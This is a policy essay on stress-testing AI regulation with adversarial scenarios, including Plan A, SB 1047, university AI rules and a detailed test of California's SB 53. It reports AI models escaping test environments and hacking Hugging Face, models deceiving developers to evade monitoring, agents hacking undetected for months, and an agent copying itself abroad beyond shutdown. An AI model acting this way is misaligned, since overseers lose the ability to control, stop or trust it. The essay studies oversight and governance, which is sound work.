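| Actors who ignore their incentives | An international safety agreement | Each country looks for a way out |
| Inconsistency | A US–China pause | Neither country can check that the other is complying |
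| Missing the main problem | Liability for AI developers | The threat of a lawsuit doesn't change the decision that matters |

The liability example is set in 2027. A fictional American company is using an AI system internally to do its research 50 times as fast, but doesn't know whether the system shares its makers' goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but stopping would give up its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but at this point there is no harm for a court to trace, and courts might not exist after a loss of control.

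The group concedes that a supporter of liability can reject this scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts will still exist to award damages, which gives developers a reason to take care in advance. Liability could also be one useful part of a larger package. The group says its method works best on proposals for a whole strategy. For a smaller policy, it suggests imagining a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it.

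This is a weak test, because one good future is enough to pass. A bank would pass the equivalent test if somebody could describe a single plausible year in which it stayed solvent. The group itself compares the test to asking for a blueprint from firms bidding on a building contract, which should be required but isn't enough to win the contract.

Scenarios can also mislead their own writers, because people find an event more likely once they have pictured it in detail. Readers can't tell from a finished story which parts the writer was sure about. The group's remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting conditions. One reader raised a different problem, that leaders often act out of pride or whim, citing American tariffs. The essay does let actors behave against their own interests, for instance through ignorance, as long as the writer explains why.

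### Testing a whole strategy

The group found a flaw in its own draft plan for the US government, in which the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. Much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so the group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

A small example shows why checking matters so much. Suppose each country values a pause that both keep at 3, a race at 1, and a pause that it secretly breaks while the other keeps it at 4. (These figures are invented.) If inspectors catch a cheat with probability $p$, and the race then resumes, cheating is worth

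$$4(1-p) + 1 \times p = 4 - 3p$$

That is more than 3 when $p$ is below one third, so both countries cheat if there are no inspections, but neither does if inspections catch cheating half the time.

The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence, AI that is better than the best people at everything, in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They trace the world's advanced AI chips, put them in data centres that both sides can inspect, and make developers publish their research.

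The group applied its own test to only some of the actors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The scenario can therefore show what might happen if the United States adopted the plan, but not whether it would adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had put the chance of adoption at 15%. By August he had raised it to 18%, after an incident at OpenAI in which AI systems broke out of a test environment, according to an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

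The most useful finding from working through the details was that the agreement has to achieve its purpose within about a decade. The group calculated that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumed that China would hide the other 1.5% and use them to build superintelligence in secret, which would take more than ten years.

That margin is smaller than it looks. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions published a day after the scenario, the AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in computing power makes this stage of research about 6 times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. In the August interview, Kokotajlo put the figure at about 3. Suppose the work would take one year with all the chips, which is close to his guess for the final stretch. Having only 1.5% of the chips is equivalent to 1.82 tenfold cuts, so a project with that share would take $s^{1.82}$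 years, where $s$ is the slowdown from one tenfold cut.

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Time for the secret project |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 years |
| 3.5 times | 10 years |
| 6 times | 26 years |
| 8 times | 44 years |

This is much cruder than the group's own model, but it shows that the plan's ten years are safe only if the slowdown is above about 3.5, the bottom of the group's range. Kokotajlo's spoken estimate is below that.

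A second danger is that chips would pile up while the agreement held, making any later race faster. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares these chips to dry tinder. Kokotajlo reckons that if the agreement collapsed after the world's computing power had grown 100-fold, research would go about ten times as fast, so a race that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. The plan proposes building new data centres with switches that let either country destroy them. As a cruder backup, American data centres could go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

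In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that data centres built to be vulnerable would tempt each side to strike first, and that a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. The fail-safe works in the group's scenario, where the agreement really has collapsed, but in a false alarm the fail-safe itself would do the damage.

Other readers found gaps in the same way, by asking what a self-interested actor would do. One commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. If that delay left China one point better off after being caught, cheating would be worth $4 - 2p$, and inspectors would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it. Another pointed out that the scenario omits the possibility that the US government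 takes over the AI companies, although the government would have strong political motives to do so.

Kokotajlo is also unhappy that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American regulation should probably come first. The group lists other weak points, including that the question of how often international agreements collapse needs more serious study. It adds that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Without one, nobody can calculate the plan's regret.

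### Looking for harms that a law would cause

While the AI Futures Project asked whether a policy would do any good, Chilson (2024), in *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, examined what damage California's Senate Bill 1047 could do in the wrong hands. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to write safety protocols and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms".

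In Chilson's first scenario, a security company sends out a faulty update in 2030 that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. The damage comes to \$400 million, and one person suffers severe kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. A small subcontractor had checked the update with a tool that relied partly on a large AI model. Chilson then plays an ambitious prosecutor:

1. The AI developer is famous and has the most money, so the prosecutor goes after it rather than the subcontractor.
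2. The damage is below the bill's \$500 million threshold, but another clause covers grave harms "of comparable severity".
3. The prosecutor's best evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care is that the harm happened.
4. The developer has already filed its safety documents with the state, so the prosecutor can search them for mistakes. Defending itself would be expensive, and it may settle even if it would win.

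In the other scenario, which doesn't depend on an accident, an official who wants to stop AI development opens an investigation into each safety protocol as it arrives and asks a court to halt work in the meantime. The official also issues guidance that developers who publish a model's weights are not taking reasonable care.

Chilson concludes that after any serious incident, developers should expect the state to pursue them whatever the facts. The support for this is that the FTC, whose rules on "unfair or deceptive" practices are similarly broad, settles an overwhelming majority of such cases. This evidence of how enforcers behave makes the fourth step the most convincing. The second and third steps depend on what a judge would accept, and nobody plays the judge. Chilson's estimate that the bill would delay new models by three to six months doesn't come from either scenario.

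The scenarios are more informative when applied to successive drafts. An early version required developers to certify a model's safety to a new state agency before training it, which a hostile official could easily have read as a power to refuse. The final version required them only to submit a copy of their protocol. Chilson thinks an aggressive agency could still exploit that wording to some extent, but the change made this harder.

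Chilson tested only for excessive enforcement. Neither scenario includes a developer who hides a dangerous ability or writes an empty protocol, so a bill could pass both tests while doing nothing for safety. Preventing excessive enforcement can also conflict with safety. For example, the ambitious prosecutor could exploit the phrase "comparable severity", but without it a developer responsible for \$490 million of damage might escape enforcement. Someone who wanted a stricter bill would probably have tested cases like this one, where the damage falls just below the threshold.

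### Fixing the pass mark first

Unlike those two tests, Poudyal's study of university AI rules had a pass mark precise enough for two people to be sure of reaching the same verdict. Poudyal froze the documents, the scenarios and the scoring rules on 20 July 2026 and began scoring the next day. Each of the six links in the chain got a score from 0 to 3. A university that scored 3 on five links and 1 on authority would fail despite averaging 2.67.

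Of the 75 cases, 55 failed. In six others the documents settled the case themselves, and in the remaining 14 they let a named person decide it under stated criteria, with a route for appeal. The table shows how many of the five universities had a complete answer in each family of scenarios.

| Family | AI assists | AI carries out a delegated task | AI acts on its own authority |
|---|---|---|---|
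| Assessment | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Representing a student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group work | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI that remembers students across a course or university | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The rules mostly failed when the AI went from helping someone to acting for them. Assessment was the exception. More universities had a complete answer for AI that produces a student's work than for AI that helps with a draft, probably because a ban is easier to write than a rule about how much help is acceptable. A more capable AI is not always a harder case for a rule, so a tester who skips to the most extreme scenario could miss a failure in a milder one.

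The study wasn't independently checked, because Poudyal alone wrote the scenarios, scored every case and audited the scores. Scenarios had to pass a plausibility and quality check, which Poudyal also marked, and all of those used got 15 or 16 out of 16. The study covered only public documents, so a university with good internal procedures would look worse than it is. Five cases were near misses, in which no link had broken but the answer was incomplete. These are probably the most useful results for the universities, because adding a single clause might fix the problem.

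### What role-play adds

One person writing a scenario plays every part and knows what every character knows. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the parts, and some will do things the organiser did not expect. The AI Futures Project runs such an exercise and values it partly because each player follows the incentives of a role. The resulting stories are therefore roughly in equilibrium, whereas someone writing a scenario alone has to check each step.

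Kokotajlo wants policymakers to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. In the *Lawfare* interview, he described how Japanese commanders rehearsed their 1942 attack on Midway. In one rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners got to judge whether this threat to their own plan was plausible, and they dismissed it because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the Japanese lost the battle.

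Chilson has since turned red-teaming into a group exercise, as described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*. Academics, technologists and students play a state attorney general, the head of an AI company or the leader of a civil rights group. Each player writes down the most selfish version of their character's motives, then looks for ways to manipulate a particular bill. This is an easy way to get adversarial scenarios without recruiting real adversaries. It also covers more interests than Chilson's essay, which listed rival companies and auditors as possible abusers of SB 1047 without explaining how either might do so.

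AI companies also rehearse scenarios, but to test themselves. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

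The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected two obstacles. An abrupt slowdown could hurt the economy, and nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The second obstacle can be used to test one of the proposals Curi mentions, a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which has support in both parties.

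According to Curi, the companies also want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. A government that hasn't held its own rehearsals would then be choosing among options that the regulated companies had prepared. Some governments have started holding rehearsals. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office to explore possible futures. CIGI's report on it, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls the findings preliminary.

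Results depend heavily on who plays. If company staff play the members of Congress, the exercise will mostly show what the staff think of Congress. A player who knows little about the law may miss an obvious loophole, and a forceful player can push the story in one direction. A few sessions can also miss a flaw by chance. If players find a particular flaw in one session out of five, the chance that three sessions all miss it is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%, and the chance that ten sessions all miss it is still about 11%. Any flaw that players do find is worth investigating, however unusual the players were.

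### Who chose the scenarios, and what changed

The person choosing an adversarial scenario should have a reason to look hard for the worst case. The table shows who chose the scenarios in each test and whether the testers set a pass mark.

| Test | Who chose the scenarios | Did they want the policy to fail? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario scrutiny | Usually the policy's proposer | No | One plausible future in which it helps |
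| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Its authors, then critics | Authors no, some critics yes | None |
| Red-teaming of SB 1047 | Chilson | Yes | None |
| University study | Poudyal | No stake either way | Fixed in advance |
| Role-play on bills | Players with selfish roles | Only within their roles | None |

Chilson, who opposed SB 1047 from the start, is the clearest case of a tester who wanted the policy to fail. An opponent has a motive to search thoroughly for failures but no reason to keep the scenarios plausible. Chilson accepts that some of the official's tactics may seem improbable, but says red teams normally consider such cases. Poudyal set limits on plausibility and fixed the pass mark, but had no opponent. None of these tests combined an opponent with limits on plausibility, for example by letting a critic choose any scenario within bounds that both sides had agreed beforehand. Mengesha's registry,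 which is only a proposal, would have an independent panel write the scenarios.

None of the tests is known to have changed a law. SB 1047 had already lost its criminal penalties, developer fees and new state agency, after ordinary criticism from opponents, when Chilson's essay appeared. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024 (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). The governor vetoed it, then signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, in autumn 2025. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss what the successor's author learned from the first bill, but those lessons came from a political fight, not from a test. The tests have changed proposals. For example, the AI Futures Project added a crash programme to its plan.

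A trial with a real product has come closer to changing a law. In Utah, companies that are unsure how the state's rules apply to their AI products can operate under a temporary agreement with its Department of Commerce. One of the first to do so made an app that supports teenagers' mental health. Chilson says that the department used what it learned to propose a bill on such apps, and that the legislature adopted a version of it. Officials saw how a company would comply in practice, which they cannot do with a written scenario or a role-play. But the trial suited a product whose failures would show up early and in small numbers. Legislators cannot test a law against AI catastrophes this way, because they would need to observe the kind of failure the law is supposed to prevent.

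## How would an existing AI law fare in such a test?

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, is the successor to the bill that Chilson red-teamed. It suits a test with a pass mark because it is short and most of its duties come with numbers. In the illustrative test below, the pass marks and many of the figures are assumptions that California has not adopted.

### The law and its pass marks

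The law has two thresholds, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than \$500 million in the previous calendar year.

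Large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion of damage.

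All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short report with each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The attorney general can sue for up to \$1 million per violation of these rules, but only if the developer is a large one.

The legislature's stated aim was more transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and it should give legislators better evidence for later rules. A fair test therefore checks whether officials learn what they need in time, rather than whether the law prevents a disaster.

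| Provision | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Compute and revenue thresholds | The full duties apply to at least 80% of the models that have a given dangerous ability |
| Published framework | The public learns that a company has weakened its framework before the company acts on the change |
| Incident reports | Officials know about an incident within 30 days of its start |
| Internal-use summaries | Officials' information is never more than six months of ordinary AI progress out of date |
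| Yearly review of the thresholds | The law changes before a dangerous ability becomes cheap enough to slip under the threshold |

### A real incident as a first check

During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

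It is unclear whether SB 53 would require a report of such an incident. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

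If a model's break-in injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe, it could be reportable only as deception. The company could answer that its models broke through the controls without deceiving anyone, or that the behaviour came up in a test. The state could reply that the test was for hacking, not deception. Theft of a model's weights is a clearer gap, since the developer doesn't have to report it until somebody gets hurt.

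The state's actions suggest that officials weren't confident in the definition. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, told officials to consider widening the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents like the ones companies had recently reported. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, had asked the state to strengthen it.

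### The same ability from less computation

Suppose that a dangerous ability needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today, ten times the threshold. If that requirement falls by a factor of $f$ each year, it reaches the threshold after

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{27}/10^{26})}{\ln f} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln f} \text{ years}$$

That is 2.1 years for a threefold yearly fall and one year for a tenfold fall.

Evidence on the size of $f$ comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

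| Halving time | Fall per year | Time until the ability is under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.1 years |

The four-month row is an extrapolation. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in October 2026 was about twice its historical pace, and if training efficiency has sped up as much, the eight-month halving time becomes four months. The data behind the eight-month figure end in 2023, and text prediction may be a poor measure of dangerous abilities, so the threefold and tenfold cases are reasonable to test.

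When the requirement reaches 10<sup>26</sup>, the largest companies will probably go on training above the threshold, because they can use the savings to build better models, so the law will still cover them. But newcomers will be able to reproduce the dangerous ability without coming under the law. Suppose five large developers have the ability and the law covers them all. One uncovered newcomer lowers the share of models covered to 5/6, or 83%, and a second lowers it to 5/7, or 71%, which is below the pass mark.

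Covered companies can also avoid the law by using less computation. A company that planned to use 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could cut its training run by a sixth and stay outside the law. With an eight-month halving time, better methods would make up the loss in about two months. A company that planned to use 10<sup>27</sup> would need more than two years, so only companies near the threshold have much reason to do this.

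The biggest companies can instead train a large model, use its outputs to train a small one, and sell only the small one. The large model still counts as a frontier model, but the small one may not, because the definition does not mention computation spent on a separate teacher model. In that case, the company would not need to provide a release report on the product the public uses.

The legislature partly anticipated this, finding that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and need further legislation. But the yearly review could make the problem worse, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend definitions that track "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading companies move to 10<sup>28</sup> operations, the natural recommendation is to raise the threshold, perhaps to 10<sup>27</sup>, and the ability in this example would then lose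 its whole margin at once.

### Models used only inside the company

If a large developer uses its new models only internally, SB 53 does better than a law that applies only to released models. The developer's framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer has to send the state regular summaries. But it doesn't have to publish release reports, because a company "deploys" a model under the law only by making it available to others. The public doesn't learn anything from the summaries either, because they are exempt from public records requests.

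Just before a quarterly summary arrives, officials' information is at least three months old. At twice the ordinary pace, those three months contain six months of ordinary progress, which is exactly the pass mark. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, which gives a lag of 3.9 to nine months. The law therefore passes at the bottom of the range and fails at the top.

A company can move this breakpoint by choosing a six-month schedule and defending it as reasonable. Any acceleration at all would then make the law fail. It can also begin its riskiest internal project the day after it sends a summary, which is close to a bank's window dressing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 60-day wait that began the day after a summary would end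 a month before the next summary was due.

The revenue threshold is a larger gap. A research company that is funded by investors and sells nothing can train a model with far more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without becoming a large frontier developer, so it does not have to provide the state with a framework or internal-use summaries. If companies keep their best models internal, some of the most important developers may have little revenue and therefore be exempt from these duties. Even a company whose revenue passes the threshold does not face the full duties until the following January.

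### Open weights from beyond the state's reach

In one scenario, a developer in another country publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, so the company legally owes the state a release report. But to enforce this, the attorney general would have to sue a company that may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws passed by New York and Illinois, which impose similar duties, but those states' attorneys general would have the same difficulty.

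The gap also exists inside California. Suppose a local company downloads the model and spends another 10<sup>25</sup> operations adapting it to break into computer networks. The adapted model is still above the threshold, because the count includes the original training. But a company is a frontier developer only if it used that much computation itself, and the local company used a tenth of the threshold. As a result, nobody within the law's reach has to produce a framework or report incidents.

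If two such models existed alongside the five that the law covers, coverage would fall to 71%. The law would fail in the same way as when training becomes cheap, even though the cost of computation hasn't changed. Counting models also understates the problem, because thousands of people can run their own copies of a single open model.

A Californian developer could save money and avoid the law by building on foreign open models instead of training its own. This would reduce the law's coverage even if no company moved abroad. Members of the public could still report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. They could warn officials about an open model's behaviour, but they would have no access to the developer's tests.

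### Progress faster than the reporting cycle

The law's deadlines run from 15 days to a year, except for the 24-hour rule for incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The table shows how far the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability would fall over each of these periods.

| Delay | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, for an incident report | 1.05 times | 1.10 times |
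| 30 days, for a changed framework | 1.09 times | 1.21 times |
| Three months, for an internal-use summary | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| One year, between reviews | 3 times | 10 times |
| Two years, for a review and a new law | 9 times | 100 times |

The 15-day incident deadline is short enough for either pace, but it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that takes the full 15 days to report must therefore discover the incident within 15 days to meet the 30-day pass mark. The governor's order mentions AI agents that worked "in some instances undetected for months" to hack other companies. If an agent goes unnoticed for 90 days, officials may not hear about it until day 105.

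The two-year delay follows from the calendar. The first recommendations on the thresholds are due by 1 January 2027. If somebody publishes a much cheaper training method the next day, the review may not take it into account until January 2028. A bill that passes in 2028 would ordinarily take effect in January 2029, as Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains. With a tenfold margin, the law keeps up only if

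$$f^{\,2} < 10, \quad \text{so} \quad f < 3.2$$

The 2.8-fold historical estimate is just inside that limit, but its plausible range extends well past the limit. Legislators don't have to wait for the review, and an urgent bill can take effect at once if two thirds of them vote for it. That would shorten the delay to months, but a two-thirds vote is hardest to get when companies and legislators disagree about whether the danger is real.

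Published frameworks also fail when progress is fast. A company under pressure from a rival can drop a safeguard from its framework on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the weaker framework up to 30 days later. By changing the framework first, the company avoids a penalty for breaking the old one. It still has to summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model, so a careful reader might notice the change, but only after the release.

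The penalty is too small to change this calculation. Suppose a large developer earns \$20 billion a year and a new model would raise that by a tenth, or about \$5.5 million a day. Delaying the model by less than five hours would then cost the developer as much as the largest fine for one violation. For a company at the \$500 million threshold, the equivalent delay is about a week. Reputation, lawsuits and the risk of harsher laws may deter companies more than the fine does.

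### A slow future

If AI improves little and causes no disasters, the law could still be a waste of money. SB 53 would probably cost little, because the largest developers published safety frameworks before it required them to. Suppose that the extra work costs five companies \$2 million each a year, and that the law would prevent one in ten catastrophes by giving officials earlier warning. It pays for itself if

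$$p \times 0.1 \times L > \$10 \text{ million}$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe and $L$ is its cost. If a catastrophe costs \$1 billion, the law's own minimum for property damage, the chance has to be above 10% a year. If it costs \$50 billion, 0.2% is enough.

In a slow future, a yearly chance of 10% is implausible, while reasonable people could disagree about 0.2%. So the law fails this test if AI can do at most about \$1 billion of damage, and may pass if rare but much larger disasters remain possible. The calculation also leaves out the value of the reports. Several years of uneventful summaries would be evidence that officials could relax the rules, though it would mislead them if progress had only paused.

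In this future, large companies may support the law because they already comply and it costs them little, while a growing rival has to set up the same procedures when its revenue passes \$500 million. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule restrains it.

### The smallest change that breaks each provision

A reverse stress test of the law gives these results.

| Provision | Smallest change that breaks it |
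|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Two uncovered developers reproduce an ability that five covered ones have |
| Revenue threshold | One important developer in a small field lives on investment instead of sales |
| Published framework | One company weakens its framework and acts on the change before publishing it |
| Incident reports | An incident goes unnoticed for 16 days, or a theft of weights injures nobody |
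| Internal-use summaries | Progress runs at slightly more than twice the ordinary pace, or a company chooses a six-month schedule |
| Yearly review | The computation needed falls more than 3.2-fold a year |

If only four developers were important and one fell below the revenue threshold, coverage would drop to 75%. Most of the other failures could also happen under conditions close to today's. The framework, incident reports and summaries could fail without any advance in AI, because of a company's choices or slow discovery of an incident. A legislator could fix those with a few words, for example by requiring companies to publish a weaker framework before it takes effect, or by removing the injury condition from the theft clause. Better wording alone would not fix the compute threshold and the yearly review, because their failure depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

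Congress could remove most of SB 53's effect in a single vote, an event the table does not include. The law gives way wherever federal law overrides it and wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a developer might also use a federal contract to escape particular duties. Recent federal proposals would instead leave room for state law. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, outlined in November 2026, described it as a floor that lets states adopt stronger protections.

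### The same test with November's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for strengthening the law, which its Government Operations Agency drew up with four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the main ones. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

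According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the deadline for reporting incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, developers would disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The changes would help most with models that stay inside companies. If testers reported to the state every two weeks, progress would have to run at about 13 times its ordinary pace before officials fell behind by six months' worth of ordinary progress. Disclosing computation would give officials a direct sign of automated research. But a company could classify an agent that improves its training code as ordinary software testing, so the disclosed figure is useful only if a tester can inspect what the agents do.

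That makes the testers' independence important. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that give them access. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about \$400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. It also reports that the investigation used a model from the same family as the attackers. The experts suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies. California's 2026 verification law still lets companies decide whether to hire an auditor.

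With a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, a company could take up to 28 days to notice an incident, rather than 15, and officials would still learn of it soon enough. If an agent went unnoticed for 90 days, officials would still learn about it only after 92 days, compared with 105 now. Testers inside the company might find it earlier, which would help far more than the new deadline. But wider reporting duties and harsher consequences give a company more reason not to look for incidents, since the deadline runs only from when it finds one.

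Cheaper training remains a problem unless the baseline standards apply to developers below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The phrase "all AI companies" suggests that they would, which would cover the newcomers but could also cover thousands of harmless small firms. The legislature wrote SB 53 partly to avoid burdening smaller companies. The recommendations do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights, because a shutdown order works only if a company can carry it out.

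New legislation could also come too late. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 13 months after the legislature returns. If the computation needed for the ability in this example falls tenfold a year, it will have fallen about 12-fold by then and will already be below the threshold. The state also has until January 2028 to certify its first verification organisations.

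The stronger law would have more trouble passing the test in the slow future. Suppose it costs the five companies \$100 million a year in total and prevents half of all catastrophes. It pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a \$1 billion catastrophe is above 20%, or that of a \$50 billion catastrophe is above 0.4%. Both thresholds are twice those for the present law, even though the stronger version prevents five times as many catastrophes.

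Companies have been less hostile than they were to SB 1047. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation, and Amodei has proposed legislation that would include outside testing and let the government block risky training. Moses expects companies to keep opposing shutdown powers that the government could use against their wishes.

### When could the state order a shutdown?

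The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost. A company that wants to keep its model running can avoid refusing outright by announcing a containment plan and asking for another week. A deadline would close that gap. For example, the law could allow a shutdown order if the company has not shown within 24 hours that it has contained the system.

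In the opposite failure, a company is willing to stop its model but can't. If an agent copies itself to rented computers abroad, the developer can no longer switch it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the obvious backup, cutting the electricity. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly, and that the realistic route is through the courts. Officials would first have to find the machines, and cutting grid power might not stop them. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues also object that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

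The smallest change that breaks the emergency power is a single copy of the model outside the developer's control. The power would work best on a model that runs entirely on the developer's own machines, where the proposed requirement to demonstrate a working shutdown would also help. The emergency power would have done little against an agent that nobody had noticed.

The trigger also must not fire too often. Bureau of AI suggests concrete warning signs for a company's own use, such as a model acting outside its test environment. As a legal trigger, that would be easy to verify but far too sensitive. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If 24 such incidents a year each led to a three-day halt, models would be off for 72 days a year. A company could avoid the halts by monitoring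 its test environments less closely.

A vague trigger has the reverse problem. If the trigger is simply an "emergency", officials must decide under pressure what counts as one, and a hostile official could use the word as Chilson's imagined ones used "comparable severity". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, notes that it is unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. In the slow future, this is the costliest part of the recommendations. A mistaken 30-day shutdown of a company with \$500 million in revenue would cost it up to \$41 million, not counting losses to customers whose systems depend on its models. In a broader objection on the Cato Institute's blog, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophe could make officials used to invoking emergency powers before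 any emergency has occurred.

A better trigger would require both a measurable event and evidence of danger, and the resulting order would expire automatically. For example, officials might act if a model is running outside its developer's control, the developer has failed to contain it within 24 hours, and an independent tester confirms that it can do serious harm. The order could lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. This trigger would still miss an undetected agent, but most of the two dozen incidents would not lead to a shutdown.

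### The EU's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

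The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The whole process, including drafting, is assumed to take a year. For an ability that now needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the table shows how much the computation needed would have to fall each year to break each combination of threshold and procedure.

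| | California's procedure (two years) | EU procedure (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> | 10-fold | 100-fold |

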